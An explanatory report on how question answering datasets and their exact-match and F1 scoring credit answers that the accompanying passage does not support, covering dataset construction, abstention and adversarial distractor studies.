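# How question answering datasets reward answers that the context does not support

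## What question answering datasets are and how they are scored

A question answering dataset is a collection of questions with stored answers. Researchers use these datasets to train and test systems that answer questions. Many datasets also supply, with each question, a passage of text that is supposed to contain the answer. The passage sometimes lacks the answer, and the usual scoring method does not detect this.

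Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, give an example from Natural Questions, a large dataset of real Google searches. The question is who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, an American television comedy, and the answer is Ted Danson. The passage describes a woman who wakes up in the afterlife, where a man named Michael, followed by Danson's name in brackets, introduces her to a heaven-like utopia he designed. The answer is correct because Michael is the villain of the story. But nothing in the passage indicates this, and a reader who knew only these lines would more likely take him for a kindly host.

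An answer can have three properties that are easy to confuse. It matches if it agrees with the reference answer stored in the dataset. It is true if it is factually correct. It is supported if the context, meaning the passage or passages a system receives with the question, establishes it in every respect the question asks about. In the example, "Ted Danson" matches and is true, but the context does not support it.

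A dataset from 2018 might store "Mike Pence" as the answer to a question about who the vice president of the United States is. An encyclopedia page from that year would support that answer, but it has been false since January 2021. A correct answer can also fail to match the stored one. Chen and colleagues mention a question about which Missouri town calls itself the Live Music Show Capital. Both "Branson" and "Branson, Missouri" are acceptable, but if the dataset stores only one of them, the other counts as a mismatch.

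Whether an answer is supported, unlike whether it is true, also depends on the context. If the context included a sentence about the end of the first season, when the heroine works out that Michael's utopia is a hell in disguise, the same answer to the same question would be supported. A question is therefore answerable or unanswerable only relative to a particular context.

### Questions, contexts and spans

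Each example in these datasets consists of a question, a context and a reference answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used collections, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. In one example, the context is a passage about weather that includes the statement that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity", which the passage supports.

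SQuAD is an extractive dataset, meaning the system answers by marking a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage, instead of composing an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose spans partly because they are easier to evaluate than free-form answers. A passage of 100 words has 5,050 possible spans. A typical extractive system scores each candidate span and returns the highest-scoring one, however poor it is, unless the designers add a way to return nothing.

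### Exact match and F1

Exact match is one of the two main scoring measures. It gives a prediction 1 if it is identical to any of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. When comparing answers, the scoring program ignores trivial differences, which in SQuAD are punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

The second measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. The program treats the prediction and the reference answer as unordered bags of words and computes two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference words that also occur in the prediction. The score is their harmonic mean:

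F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two people who answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter phrase is the reference and the longer one is the prediction, exact match is 0. Scoring ignores "the", so the prediction has four words. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1, and the dataset score is the average over all questions. Human annotators reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD's test set, and most of their mismatches came from inessential words such as "movement of".

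Shared words are only a rough guide to shared meaning. If the reference is "Fourth Assessment Report" and a system answers "Third Assessment Report", two of the three words in each match, so F1 is again 0.67. A wrong answer can therefore get the same score as a correct answer that is phrased differently.

A more serious limitation for this report is that neither formula uses the context, since both only compare one string with another. "Ted Danson" scores 1 on both measures with the passage about the afterlife, and it would still score 1 if someone replaced that passage with an unrelated one. In an extractive task the system can only return words that occur in the passage, but a passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it.

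Evaluators can score support directly. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) had systems return an answer and a pointer to a paragraph. Human raters then judged whether the answer was understandable and whether the paragraph fully supported it. The score was the share of questions on which most raters said yes to both, and it did not use reference answers. The drawback is that people must read every new answer, which takes much more work than comparing strings, a method that also gives the same result every time.

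Matching takes little computation, which helps explain why researchers still use it for testing in 2026 and now use it for training too. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) taught language models to use a search engine through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) presents exact match as a representative reward for search agents, which are models that search repeatedly while they reason. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses F1 instead: an exact match earns the full reward, a partial match earns its F1 if that is at least 0.3, and anything lower earns nothing. Under this rule, an answer naming the wrong assessment report would earn two thirds of the full reward.

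*SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) still reports exact match and F1 on Natural Questions and other datasets of its generation. On harder benchmarks, it uses a language model to judge whether the answer is correct. Such a judge can recognise a paraphrase, which removes the Branson problem, but if it only compares the answer with the reference, it is no better than exact match at detecting missing support. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to rewards based on the final answer alone: an agent can reach the right answer from a few of the clues in a question and ignore its other conditions. The same problem occurs in the *Good Place* example, where "bad guy" is the ignored condition.

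### How questions and passages come together

Whether a context is likely to support its reference answer depends a good deal on which came first, the question or the passage.

To build SQuAD, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the shortest segment that answered each one. People who have just read a paragraph seldom ask about something that is missing from it. When other workers later answered the development and test questions, 2.6% of the questions were marked unanswerable by at least one worker. This method also makes the questions resemble the passages. Rajpurkar and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and urged workers to use their own words, but Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, still found the overlap in wording artificially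 large.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by first gathering about 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia and quiz-league websites. They then collected documents from the web and Wikipedia and kept those that contained the answer's words. For most of the dataset, nobody read the documents to see whether they answered the questions.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) paired queries that people had typed into Google with Wikipedia pages, each from the top five search results for its query. An annotator read the page and marked a passage that answered the question, along with a short answer inside it where one existed, or recorded that the page had no answer.

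| Dataset | Who asked the question | Asker knew the answer | Asker saw the passage | Source of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | The paragraph that prompted the question |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Yes | No | Automatic search, with a filter for the answer's words |
| Natural Questions | Google users | No | No | Google search, then a human reading |

The person who searched for the bad guy in *The Good Place* had not seen the passage that was later paired with the question. The phrase "bad guy" came from what that person wanted to know, and the Wikipedia writer had no reason to address it. Such gaps are to be expected when questions are written before they are paired with passages, and only a check after the pairing can find them.

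*QA Dataset Explosion (2021)*, a survey of question answering datasets, makes a related distinction between information-seeking questions, whose askers want to know the answer, and probing questions, whose writers want to test the reader. Some questions could fit either category. For example, a prospective student might ask which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree, but that question comes from SQuAD, a dataset of probing questions.

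### Answering by search, and declining to answer

In open-domain question answering, the system receives only the question and has to draw on a large collection, such as all of Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues converted Natural Questions to this format. They kept only the questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), about 88,000 of the 307,373 training examples, and discarded the accompanying pages. This removed every question that the annotators had left without an answer, as well as the record of which text supports each answer.

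Such systems today commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches passages that look relevant and a language model receives them with the question and writes an answer. The context is whatever the search returns. The model also has parametric knowledge, which it retains from training, so it may correctly answer that Danson plays the villain without any passage. A correct answer from a RAG system is therefore weak evidence that the passages supported it.

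The standard precise definition of "support" is entailment. A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) when a reader of the text would conclude that the statement is true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The *Good Place* passage entails that Ted Danson plays Michael and contradicts the statement that Michael had no part in designing the utopia. It leaves open whether Danson plays the bad guy, so an entailment test should reject the answer even though it is correct.

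A system that finds no support for an answer can abstain (decline to answer). *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added unanswerable questions to SQuAD and scored abstention on them as 1 and any other response as 0. Abstention also lets a system answer fewer questions more reliably. If a system ranks 1,000 questions by its confidence and answers only the top 200, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 20%. Researchers compare systems by their accuracy at equal coverage.

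### The claim to be examined

Chen and colleagues used entailment to check the answers of a question answering system. They concluded that existing datasets encourage models to answer when the context lacks sufficient information, which suggested to them that fully verifying an answer is hard. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The builders of many datasets assume that each context contains the answer to its question.
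2. The scoring gives credit for matching the reference answer and none for support.
3. Developers train and rank models by these scores, and the models therefore answer whether or not the context supports an answer.
4. So the labels in a dataset cannot certify that an answer is fully verified.

The second premise follows from the formulas. The first holds for some datasets but not for others, such as Natural Questions in its original form. As for the third, exact match rewards guessing when every question has a reference answer, because abstaining always scores 0 while a guess with a 10% chance of matching scores 0.1 on average. Experiments have to test whether models actually learn to guess.

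The conclusion holds only if the builders' assumption that every context supports its reference answer is sometimes wrong. If the assumption were always right, a match would be good evidence of support, so how often it fails matters a great deal. The conclusion does not need the third premise, because a match would earn the same credit however the model arrived at it.

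## Datasets in which every question has an answer, and what models learn from them

Chen and colleagues' conclusion depends on how dataset builders treat questions that the context does not answer. The builders of several influential datasets either never collected such questions or collected them and then excluded them. A model trained on these datasets gets no examples in which the right response is to give no answer.

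### How unanswerable questions drop out

SQuAD's crowdworkers had to highlight an answer for every question they wrote, so the dataset could not include questions without answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues held that SQuAD passages entail their answers, while passages in fill-in-the-blank datasets merely suggest them.

SQuAD's questions were written from its passages, and most of the passages support the stored answers, but some do not. One question asks for the main goal of criminal punishment, and the stored answer comes from a sentence that describes crime control as "a major goal" of punishment, which need not be the main one. Rajpurkar and colleagues placed this example in a category for questions that have no unique answer or whose stored answer they disagreed with. The category made up 6.1% of the 192 examples they examined by hand.

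For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) deliberately included questions that the text does not answer, which SQuAD excluded. They thought the ability to recognise inadequate information was important and had been overlooked. The dataset has 119,633 questions about 12,744 CNN news articles. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions saw only an article's headline and summary points, so they could not know whether the full article answered their questions. A second group read the article and either highlighted an answer or recorded that the article gave too little information. Where they disagreed, a third group chose among their answers or rejected them all.

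After this process, at least two workers agreed on an answer for 86.0% of the questions. For another 9.5% they agreed that the article had no answer, and for 4.5% they reached no agreement. One of the inconclusive questions was whose mother is moving to the White House. The article reports that Barack Obama's mother-in-law, Marian Robinson, will live there, but it never mentions Michelle Obama. Most readers could name her, but only from their own knowledge.

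Trischler and colleagues then ran all their experiments on the 86% of questions with agreed answers, and left identifying unanswerable questions for future work. In the article that introduced SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues say that the NewsQA team excluded unanswerable questions from the final dataset. This seems slightly too strong, because the team kept the questions without agreed answers in the corpus, specially marked, and Microsoft's project page, *NewsQA dataset*, still states that questions may be unanswerable. But the first published scores on NewsQA, which later systems had to beat, came only from answerable questions.

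The open version of Natural Questions has no unanswerable questions because Lee and colleagues kept only those with a short answer. Their training procedure also skipped any question for which none of the passages retrieved from Wikipedia contained the words of the reference answer. This affected less than 10% of the examples. In these cases, the search had probably failed and a cautious system should have declined to answer, but the model learned nothing from them.

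The most systematic filtering took place in a competition on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 question answering datasets to a single format to test whether systems could handle kinds of data they had not trained on. It used six for training, six for development and six for a hidden final test. The organisers cut each passage to its first 800 tokens and required every answer to appear as a span in the passage. Several of the source datasets had contained questions or passages that broke this last rule.

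| Source | What the MRQA organisers removed |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | Questions with no answer, and questions on which annotators disagreed |
| DuoRC (questions on film plots) | Questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable |
| RelationExtraction (questions generated from templates) | All negative examples |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | Abstracts that did not contain the exact answer |
| Natural Questions | Questions without a short answer |

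Requiring every question to have an answer in the text excludes unanswerable questions that arise naturally, as DuoRC shows. DuoRC's question writers read one plot summary of a film, and its answerers read a different summary of the same film. Some questions therefore had no answer in the second summary, much as a user's question may have no answer in the pages a search engine returns.

Fisch and colleagues gave four reasons for requiring answers to be spans. Extractive answers are easier to score with stable measures, many popular datasets were already extractive, it is easier to convert multiple-choice questions to spans than the reverse, and unanswerable questions are hard to synthesize reliably for datasets that lack them. The organisers had tried to generate unanswerable questions automatically and found that this introduced a lot of noise. This could happen if a program labels a passage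 as lacking the answer because the answer's words are absent, since it would mislabel every passage that expresses the answer in different words.

This is a good reason not to invent unanswerable questions for SQuAD, but a weaker one for discarding those already in NewsQA and DuoRC, which people had identified by reading. The organisers wanted a uniform task and acknowledged that it did not test unanswerable questions, which they considered an important but separate challenge.

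The organisers applied the same filter when training their baseline, the simple system that competitors had to beat. It used BERT, a Google language model that could read at most 512 tokens at once, so they cut longer inputs into overlapping chunks. During training they kept only the chunks that contained the answer, but during testing they ran the model on every chunk and returned the highest-scoring span overall. The model therefore had to score chunks without an answer, although it had never trained on one. At least one of the ten teams that entered changed this. Apple's Delphi system also trained on negative examples and had a no-answer option.

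### Why a guess always pays

SQuAD's original scoring rules give no credit for abstaining. A copy of the scoring program, Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, includes a warning that an unanswered question "will receive score 0". A wrong answer also receives 0, so a guess with some chance of matching scores higher on average than abstaining. The F1 metric makes guessing more attractive because it gives partial credit for even one word shared with the reference answer.

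Guessing can affect rankings considerably. Suppose a system has good evidence for 800 of 1,000 questions and answers 85% of them correctly. For the other 200 it has no evidence, but a guess would match the expected answer 15% of the time. Its exact match score is 68% (680 matches) if it abstains on those 200 and 71% (710 matches) if it guesses. The version that guesses ranks higher, although it gives 170 more wrong answers. A deduction for wrong answers could reverse the order, but SQuAD, NewsQA and the MRQA competition had none.

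Trischler and colleagues' data show a hint of this effect. They labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions by the kind of reasoning each one required, and judged 54 of them (5.4%) to have no answer or no unique answer in the passage. On these questions, one of their models scored higher than the human annotators. Presumably people gave varied responses where the text was inconclusive, while the model had learned which kinds of span SQuAD's workers tended to highlight. But 54 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

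For extractive models, this incentive mainly affected developers, who chose designs by their scores. The models' training objective was the probability of the reference span, not exact match, and most models had no output that meant "no answer", so they could not have abstained under any scoring rule. The incentive is more direct in Search-R1 and similar recent systems, where exact match is the reward that training maximises.

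### How probabilities conceal missing evidence

One might expect an extractive model to reveal its doubts by giving every span in an irrelevant passage a low probability. The standard design makes this impossible. The model first gives each candidate span i a score sᵢ, which can be any number. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The denominator sums over all candidate spans in the passage, so their probabilities always add up to 1. If the passage contains no answer, the model must still divide all the probability among wrong spans.

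Adding the same constant c to every score multiplies the function's numerator and denominator by exp(c), which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores.

Suppose a passage has three candidate spans with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In a second passage, the scores are −6, −7 and −8. These scores rate all three spans as much less suitable, but the probabilities are the same because the differences between the scores are the same.

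Now let the model also choose a no-answer option, with a score of 0 in both passages.

| Scores of the three spans | Best span, without the option | Best span, with the option | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.610 | 0.083 |
| −6, −7, −8 | 0.665 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

With the extra option, the model answers in the first passage and abstains with near certainty in the second. Without that option, a probability of 0.665 means only that this span is the most likely answer if one of the three spans is correct. It does not measure how likely the passage is to contain an answer.

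The overall level of the scores could still indicate whether a passage contains an answer, but training only on answerable questions does not teach the model to use it that way. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct span, and adding the same constant to every span's score does not change it. A model could score every span in an irrelevant passage at 50 without penalty, because its training data contains no irrelevant passages.

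### Overconfidence across several paragraphs

This became a practical problem when researchers applied models to whole documents. A simple method is to run the model on each paragraph separately and return the span with the highest score before the softmax. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) found that models trained in the usual way could be very poor at this, and they offered two hypotheses about why.

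Their first hypothesis was that the scores for one paragraph can all be arbitrarily higher than the scores for another, because adding a constant to every score for a paragraph changes nothing. Their second was that a model trained only on paragraphs with answers may come to rely on patterns that work only when an answer is known to exist.

Their examples from SQuAD fit the second hypothesis well. For the question "Who was Warsz?", the model extracted "nobleman" from a paragraph describing Warsz as a 12th- or 13th-century nobleman who owned a village. But it gave more confidence to Maria Skłodowska-Curie, from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw. For a question about how many tree species are in the rainforest, the model ranked 1,160,000, an area in square miles, above the correct 1,100. Both wrong answers have roughly the right type, a person for a "who" question and a number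 for a "how many" question. If the model had seen only the wrong paragraph, type alone would have been enough for it to give a confident answer.

Clark and Gardner tried several remedies, all of which added training paragraphs that don't contain an answer. The most successful was shared normalization. The model still reads each paragraph separately, but the denominator of the softmax sums over the spans of all the paragraphs sampled for the question.

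Suppose the spans in one paragraph have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with the correct span scoring 2, and the spans in an irrelevant paragraph have scores of 5, 4 and 3. Under the ordinary objective, the correct span has a probability of 0.665 and a loss of 0.41, regardless of the scores in the irrelevant paragraph. If the two paragraphs share a denominator, its probability falls to 0.032 and its loss rises to 3.46. Training can then reduce the loss by lowering the irrelevant paragraph's scores. If they fall to −6, −7 and −8, the probability of the correct span returns to about 0.665.

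Another remedy was an explicit no-answer option. For each paragraph the model computes an additional score z, and the loss becomes

−log[ exp(sₐ) / (exp(z) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) ]  if span a is the answer

−log[ exp(z) / (exp(z) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) ]  if the paragraph has no answer

This teaches the model to raise the no-answer score z when no span answers the question. Scores from different paragraphs may still not be comparable, because the model could add the same constant to z and all the span scores for a paragraph without changing the loss. Clark and Gardner suggested that this might be why the no-answer option helped less than shared normalization.

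They tested the remedies on SQuAD by joining all the paragraphs from an article into one document. The ordinary model began to lose accuracy once it read more than two paragraphs. The model with shared normalization had its best F1, 72.4, with 15 paragraphs, and did not lose accuracy as more were added. On TriviaQA, where the contexts are web documents, it reached an F1 of 71.3, compared with 56.7 for the previous best system. On the standard SQuAD task with a single paragraph, the ordinary model had an F1 of 80.8. The no-answer option lowered this by less than 0.1 and shared normalization by about 0.6.

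On the full TriviaQA set, shared normalization tied with a simpler remedy, in which the model read the sampled paragraphs joined together. Shared normalization was clearly better on a small subset where people had confirmed that the document contained enough information. Clark and Gardner inferred that it was better at extracting answers that the text clearly states, and worse at guessing in other cases. If they are right, the two models tied on the full set because the simpler one's successful guesses made up for its weaker reading.

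However, shared normalization does not teach a model to abstain. Each training sample had to include at least one paragraph with the answer, so the model learned which paragraph was the better source but not how to recognize when none of them contained the answer. Clark and Gardner did not measure abstention either. They used the no-answer option to improve the choice between paragraphs, and scored the result by F1 on questions with reference answers.

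A team at the University of Wrocław measured how well a model could reject a passage. *A Talker Ensemble* (Chorowski, Łańcucki and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's chatbot, which shared first place in a 2017 competition for conversational systems. To answer a factual question, it retrieved 20 to 40 Wikipedia passages and ran an extractive model, FastQA, on each one. The team had trained FastQA on SQuAD and reported that it often gave nonsensical answers when a passage was off-topic. They attributed this to SQuAD's guarantee that each question has an answer in its passage, but gave no figure for how often it happened.

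To correct it, they paired SQuAD questions with passages from their search engine, most of which lacked the answer. They added a special token to the end of every passage, which the model could select when the answer was missing. After training on these examples, the model rejected 87% of the passages it should have rejected. But its F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions was 58, compared with 72.3 for the original model. The team considered this drop too large and left the feature out.

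Even with an error rate of 13%, if a search returned 20 to 40 irrelevant passages, the model would extract an answer from about three to five of them on average.

Clark and Gardner's no-answer option lowered performance on SQuAD by almost nothing, while the Wrocław team's lowered F1 by 14 points. The models, negative passages and training procedures all differed, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered, but Clark and Gardner's result shows that a large loss is not inevitable. In both experiments, changing the training data changed how the models treated passages without an answer, which is fairly direct evidence that guaranteeing an answer contributes to the problem.

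### Matching types and keywords

Clark and Gardner's second hypothesis leaves open which patterns a model might learn instead of reading carefully. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) proposed the heuristic that an answer should be of the type the question calls for, such as a date for "when", and should appear close to important words from the question.

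One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage begins by mentioning building activity in palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists some of the best examples, each with its dates. Fully understanding the passage requires connecting the two sentences. But a system could find the correct answer, "1688-1692", just by looking for a date near the words "St. Kazimierz Church".

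To see how far such matching could go, Weissenborn and colleagues built a deliberately crude model. It took the expected answer type from the question word, or from a phrase such as "what year". It gave every span of up to ten words a type score, based on the span and the five words on each side, and added a second score for how many question words appeared within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. Apart from these features, the model did not represent word order or sentence structure. It reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD, compared with 51.0 for the model that Rajpurkar and colleagues had published with the dataset. On NewsQA, its F1 was only 36.6.

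They then built FastQA, the model that the Wrocław team later used, which reads the words in sequence. Marking each word of the passage that also occurred in the question raised the F1 of an early version from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished model reached 77.1 on the test set, close to the best systems of the time, and an extended version surpassed all previously reported results for single models.

Weissenborn and colleagues also examined FastQA's answers by hand. They judged that the heuristic accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. In one error, the question asks which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism. The answer is Taoism, but the model took its answer from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, which has the right type and contains a word from the question. Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that FastQA, and probably other models with similar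 scores, had mostly learned to match types and context.

The model's errors are better evidence that it relies on the heuristic than its correct answers are. A correct answer will usually have the right type and stand near words from the question, so the heuristic would fit most correct answers even if the model read perfectly. But there were only 55 errors, and classifying them required judgement.

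Part of the explanation is how people wrote the questions. Trischler and colleagues tested a method that only looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving rarer words more weight. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions, but for only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. NewsQA's articles are longer, which makes the task harder, but a large gap remained when the researchers lengthened SQuAD's documents to a similar size. Keyword matching works much better on SQuAD because its question writers could see the paragraph while they wrote, unlike NewsQA's.

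### Evidence that SQuAD requires both question and passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) compared SQuAD with several rival datasets and found it unusually well designed. They trained models on corrupted versions of each dataset. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered possible answers among them. In the passage-only version, they assigned questions at random. If a model still does well on either version, the dataset does not require it to combine the question and the passage.

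| Dataset | Full data | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN (accuracy, %) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What, strict version (accuracy, %) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, named entities (accuracy, %) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |

On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of artificial puzzles, a model that saw only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% with both the question and the passage. On SQuAD, models did poorly when they saw only the question or only the passage.

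The comparison somewhat favors SQuAD. In the Children's Book Test, a model chooses from ten candidates, so random guessing gives 10%, and Who-did-What has only 3.5 candidates on average. A SQuAD passage has thousands of possible spans, so a random guess almost never matches. Still, the difference between 79.1 and 14.8 is too large to dismiss.

Kaushik and Lipton's result is compatible with Weissenborn and colleagues' heuristic. Keyword matching needs both the question and the passage, so it fails when either is corrupted. SQuAD requires a model to compare the two, but this does not mean the model must check whether the passage establishes the answer.

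### What distracting sentences reveal

One way to separate matching from understanding is to add a sentence that satisfies the heuristic but does not answer the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this for 1,000 SQuAD questions. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division that handles foreign television distribution.
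2. The program picks a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

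Jia and Liang added the resulting sentence to the end of the paragraph. When several versions remained, they tested each one on a model and kept the one that gave the worst score. The original evidence was still in the paragraph, so the correct answer did not change.

Adding a sentence to the context lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. None of the models was robust, including the twelve that the researchers had not used while developing the method. The researchers then examined four models on questions that these had answered correctly without the added sentence. In 96.6% of the new errors, the model took its answer from that sentence.

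Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Most of this drop probably comes from AddSent selecting the worst of several attempts, which gives people more chances to make an occasional mistake. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence. A fairer comparison adds one approved sentence chosen at random, without trying it on the model first. Human F1 then fell by 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the models' average fell by almost 29 points, to 46.6.

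The questions that models still answered correctly also suggest keyword matching. For BiDAF, one of the stronger models, 41.5% of these questions shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the questions it failed. The distractor was less likely to mislead the model when the true evidence closely repeated the question's wording. On a question about how Kenya curbs corruption, a sentence stating that Tanzania is curbing corruption misled BiDAF into answering "corruption".

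Jia and Liang also trained a version of BiDAF on examples with added sentences, which raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the test slightly, placing the distractor at the start of the paragraph and using different fake answers, it scored 39.2, only about five points better than a model with ordinary training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

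All sixteen models are now obsolete, and their scores don't show what current language models can do, but they do show what training on SQuAD rewarded. When Rajpurkar and colleagues added unanswerable questions to the dataset in 2018, they cited both the heuristic and the distractor results, and named the guarantee that every question has an answer as one root cause. With that guarantee, a model only has to find the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text entails the answer.

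This explanation is plausible, but the distractor experiment does not test it directly. Every paragraph still contained the correct answer, so a model that abstained would have been wrong too. The errors show that the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that resembles it. That weakness would make unsupported answers more likely when the evidence is missing, but Jia and Liang did not test paragraphs with the evidence removed.

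Weak reading and failure to abstain have partly separate causes. An extractive model without a no-answer option would return a span from an irrelevant passage even if its reading were perfect. A model with that option can still select text from a sentence that only resembles an answer.

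## Passages that contain the answer's words but not the evidence

Once the questions that have no answer are removed from a dataset, every remaining passage is supposed to contain an answer. For some datasets, the only check is whether the passage contains the words of the reference answer. A passage can pass this check by using those words in another context, and the question then counts as answerable even though the passage doesn't answer it. The passage that names Ted Danson without presenting him as a villain has this fault even though a human annotator chose it, and when a program chooses the passages, no one is in a position to notice the fault.

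### Distant supervision in TriviaQA

Distant supervision means labelling examples with an automatic rule that is usually right, instead of asking people to judge each one. In question answering, the usual rule is that a document answers a question if it contains the words of the answer. Joshi and colleagues applied this rule to TriviaQA in four steps:

1. They collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped questions of fewer than four tokens.
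2. They sent each question, without its answer, to the Bing search engine. They discarded results from trivia sites, which might simply repeat the question with its answer, and downloaded the top ten pages that remained.
3. A program identified the people, places and other things named in the question, and they added the Wikipedia articles about them.
4. They deleted every document that did not contain the answer's words.

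Removing documents that lacked the answer's words left 95,956 questions and 662,659 documents. The unfiltered collection, which the team also released, has 110,495 questions, so about 13% of them had no document with the answer's words. Joshi and colleagues noted that documents without the answer could be used to teach models when to abstain, but left this to future work.

They also gave an example of how the rule can fail. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. One document supports this answer by stating that the campaign inspired both the novel *The Guns of Navarone* and the film. But the rule would also accept a sentence that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American war film and names its director.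 That sentence confirms the year and the genre but does not mention the campaign.

Training an extractive model adds a further approximation, because the model needs a particular span to learn from. Joshi and colleagues trained BiDAF on the first occurrence of the answer's words in each document. The documents average 2,895 words, so even when a document contains the evidence, the answer may first appear in a different part of it.

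### What the TriviaQA audit measured

To test how often the rule holds, Joshi and colleagues had one person try to answer 986 questions from their Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from web documents, abstaining if the necessary facts were missing. By this test, the documents contained those facts for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. The questions the annotator answered correctly became a verified set of 1,975 combinations of question, document and answer.

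The annotator needed to find only a minimal set of facts, not confirmation of every detail in the question. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. A document stating that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City was enough.

There is a reasonable case for accepting a document that settles only one clue. If the question is sound, only one person fits all three clues, so that document also settles the answer. But the reader then has to trust that the other clues are correct. A document that covered every clue might contradict the question, because Young formally became president of the church in December 1847. Fewer documents would pass if they had to support the answer in every respect, so 79.7% and 75.4% are upper estimates of full support.

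The need for outside knowledge is another reason to read the figures this way. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 Wikipedia questions with their evidence and found that 17% required common sense or facts from elsewhere. For example, one question asks for the female member of the pop duo Eurythmics, and the document names the members, Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart. Most people would accept this as support, but the answer depends on knowing that Annie is usually a woman's name.

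Annotator error could instead make the documents look worse than they are, since a single person reading long documents probably overlooked some evidence. The published counts are also inconsistent. The verified set has 881 Wikipedia questions and 1,055 web questions, which would be 89% and 78% of those audited. The share of Wikipedia questions without evidence could therefore be closer to one in ten than one in five.

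### Can high scores expose unsupported answers?

If a careful reader who relies only on the documents can answer about 80% of the questions, a system that scores well above 80% on the same questions must be getting credit for some unsupported answers, unless the reader missed some of the evidence. If the reader missed the evidence for 5% of the questions, for example, a perfect system could score about 85% with only supported answers.

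Clark and Gardner's F1 of 71.3 on TriviaQA's web documents was below this 80% limit. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models averaged about 90% on TriviaQA questions with accompanying passages. But the researchers had prepared this set to include a passage supporting each reference answer, so the limit does not apply. Testing the limit would require a current model's score on the original documents.

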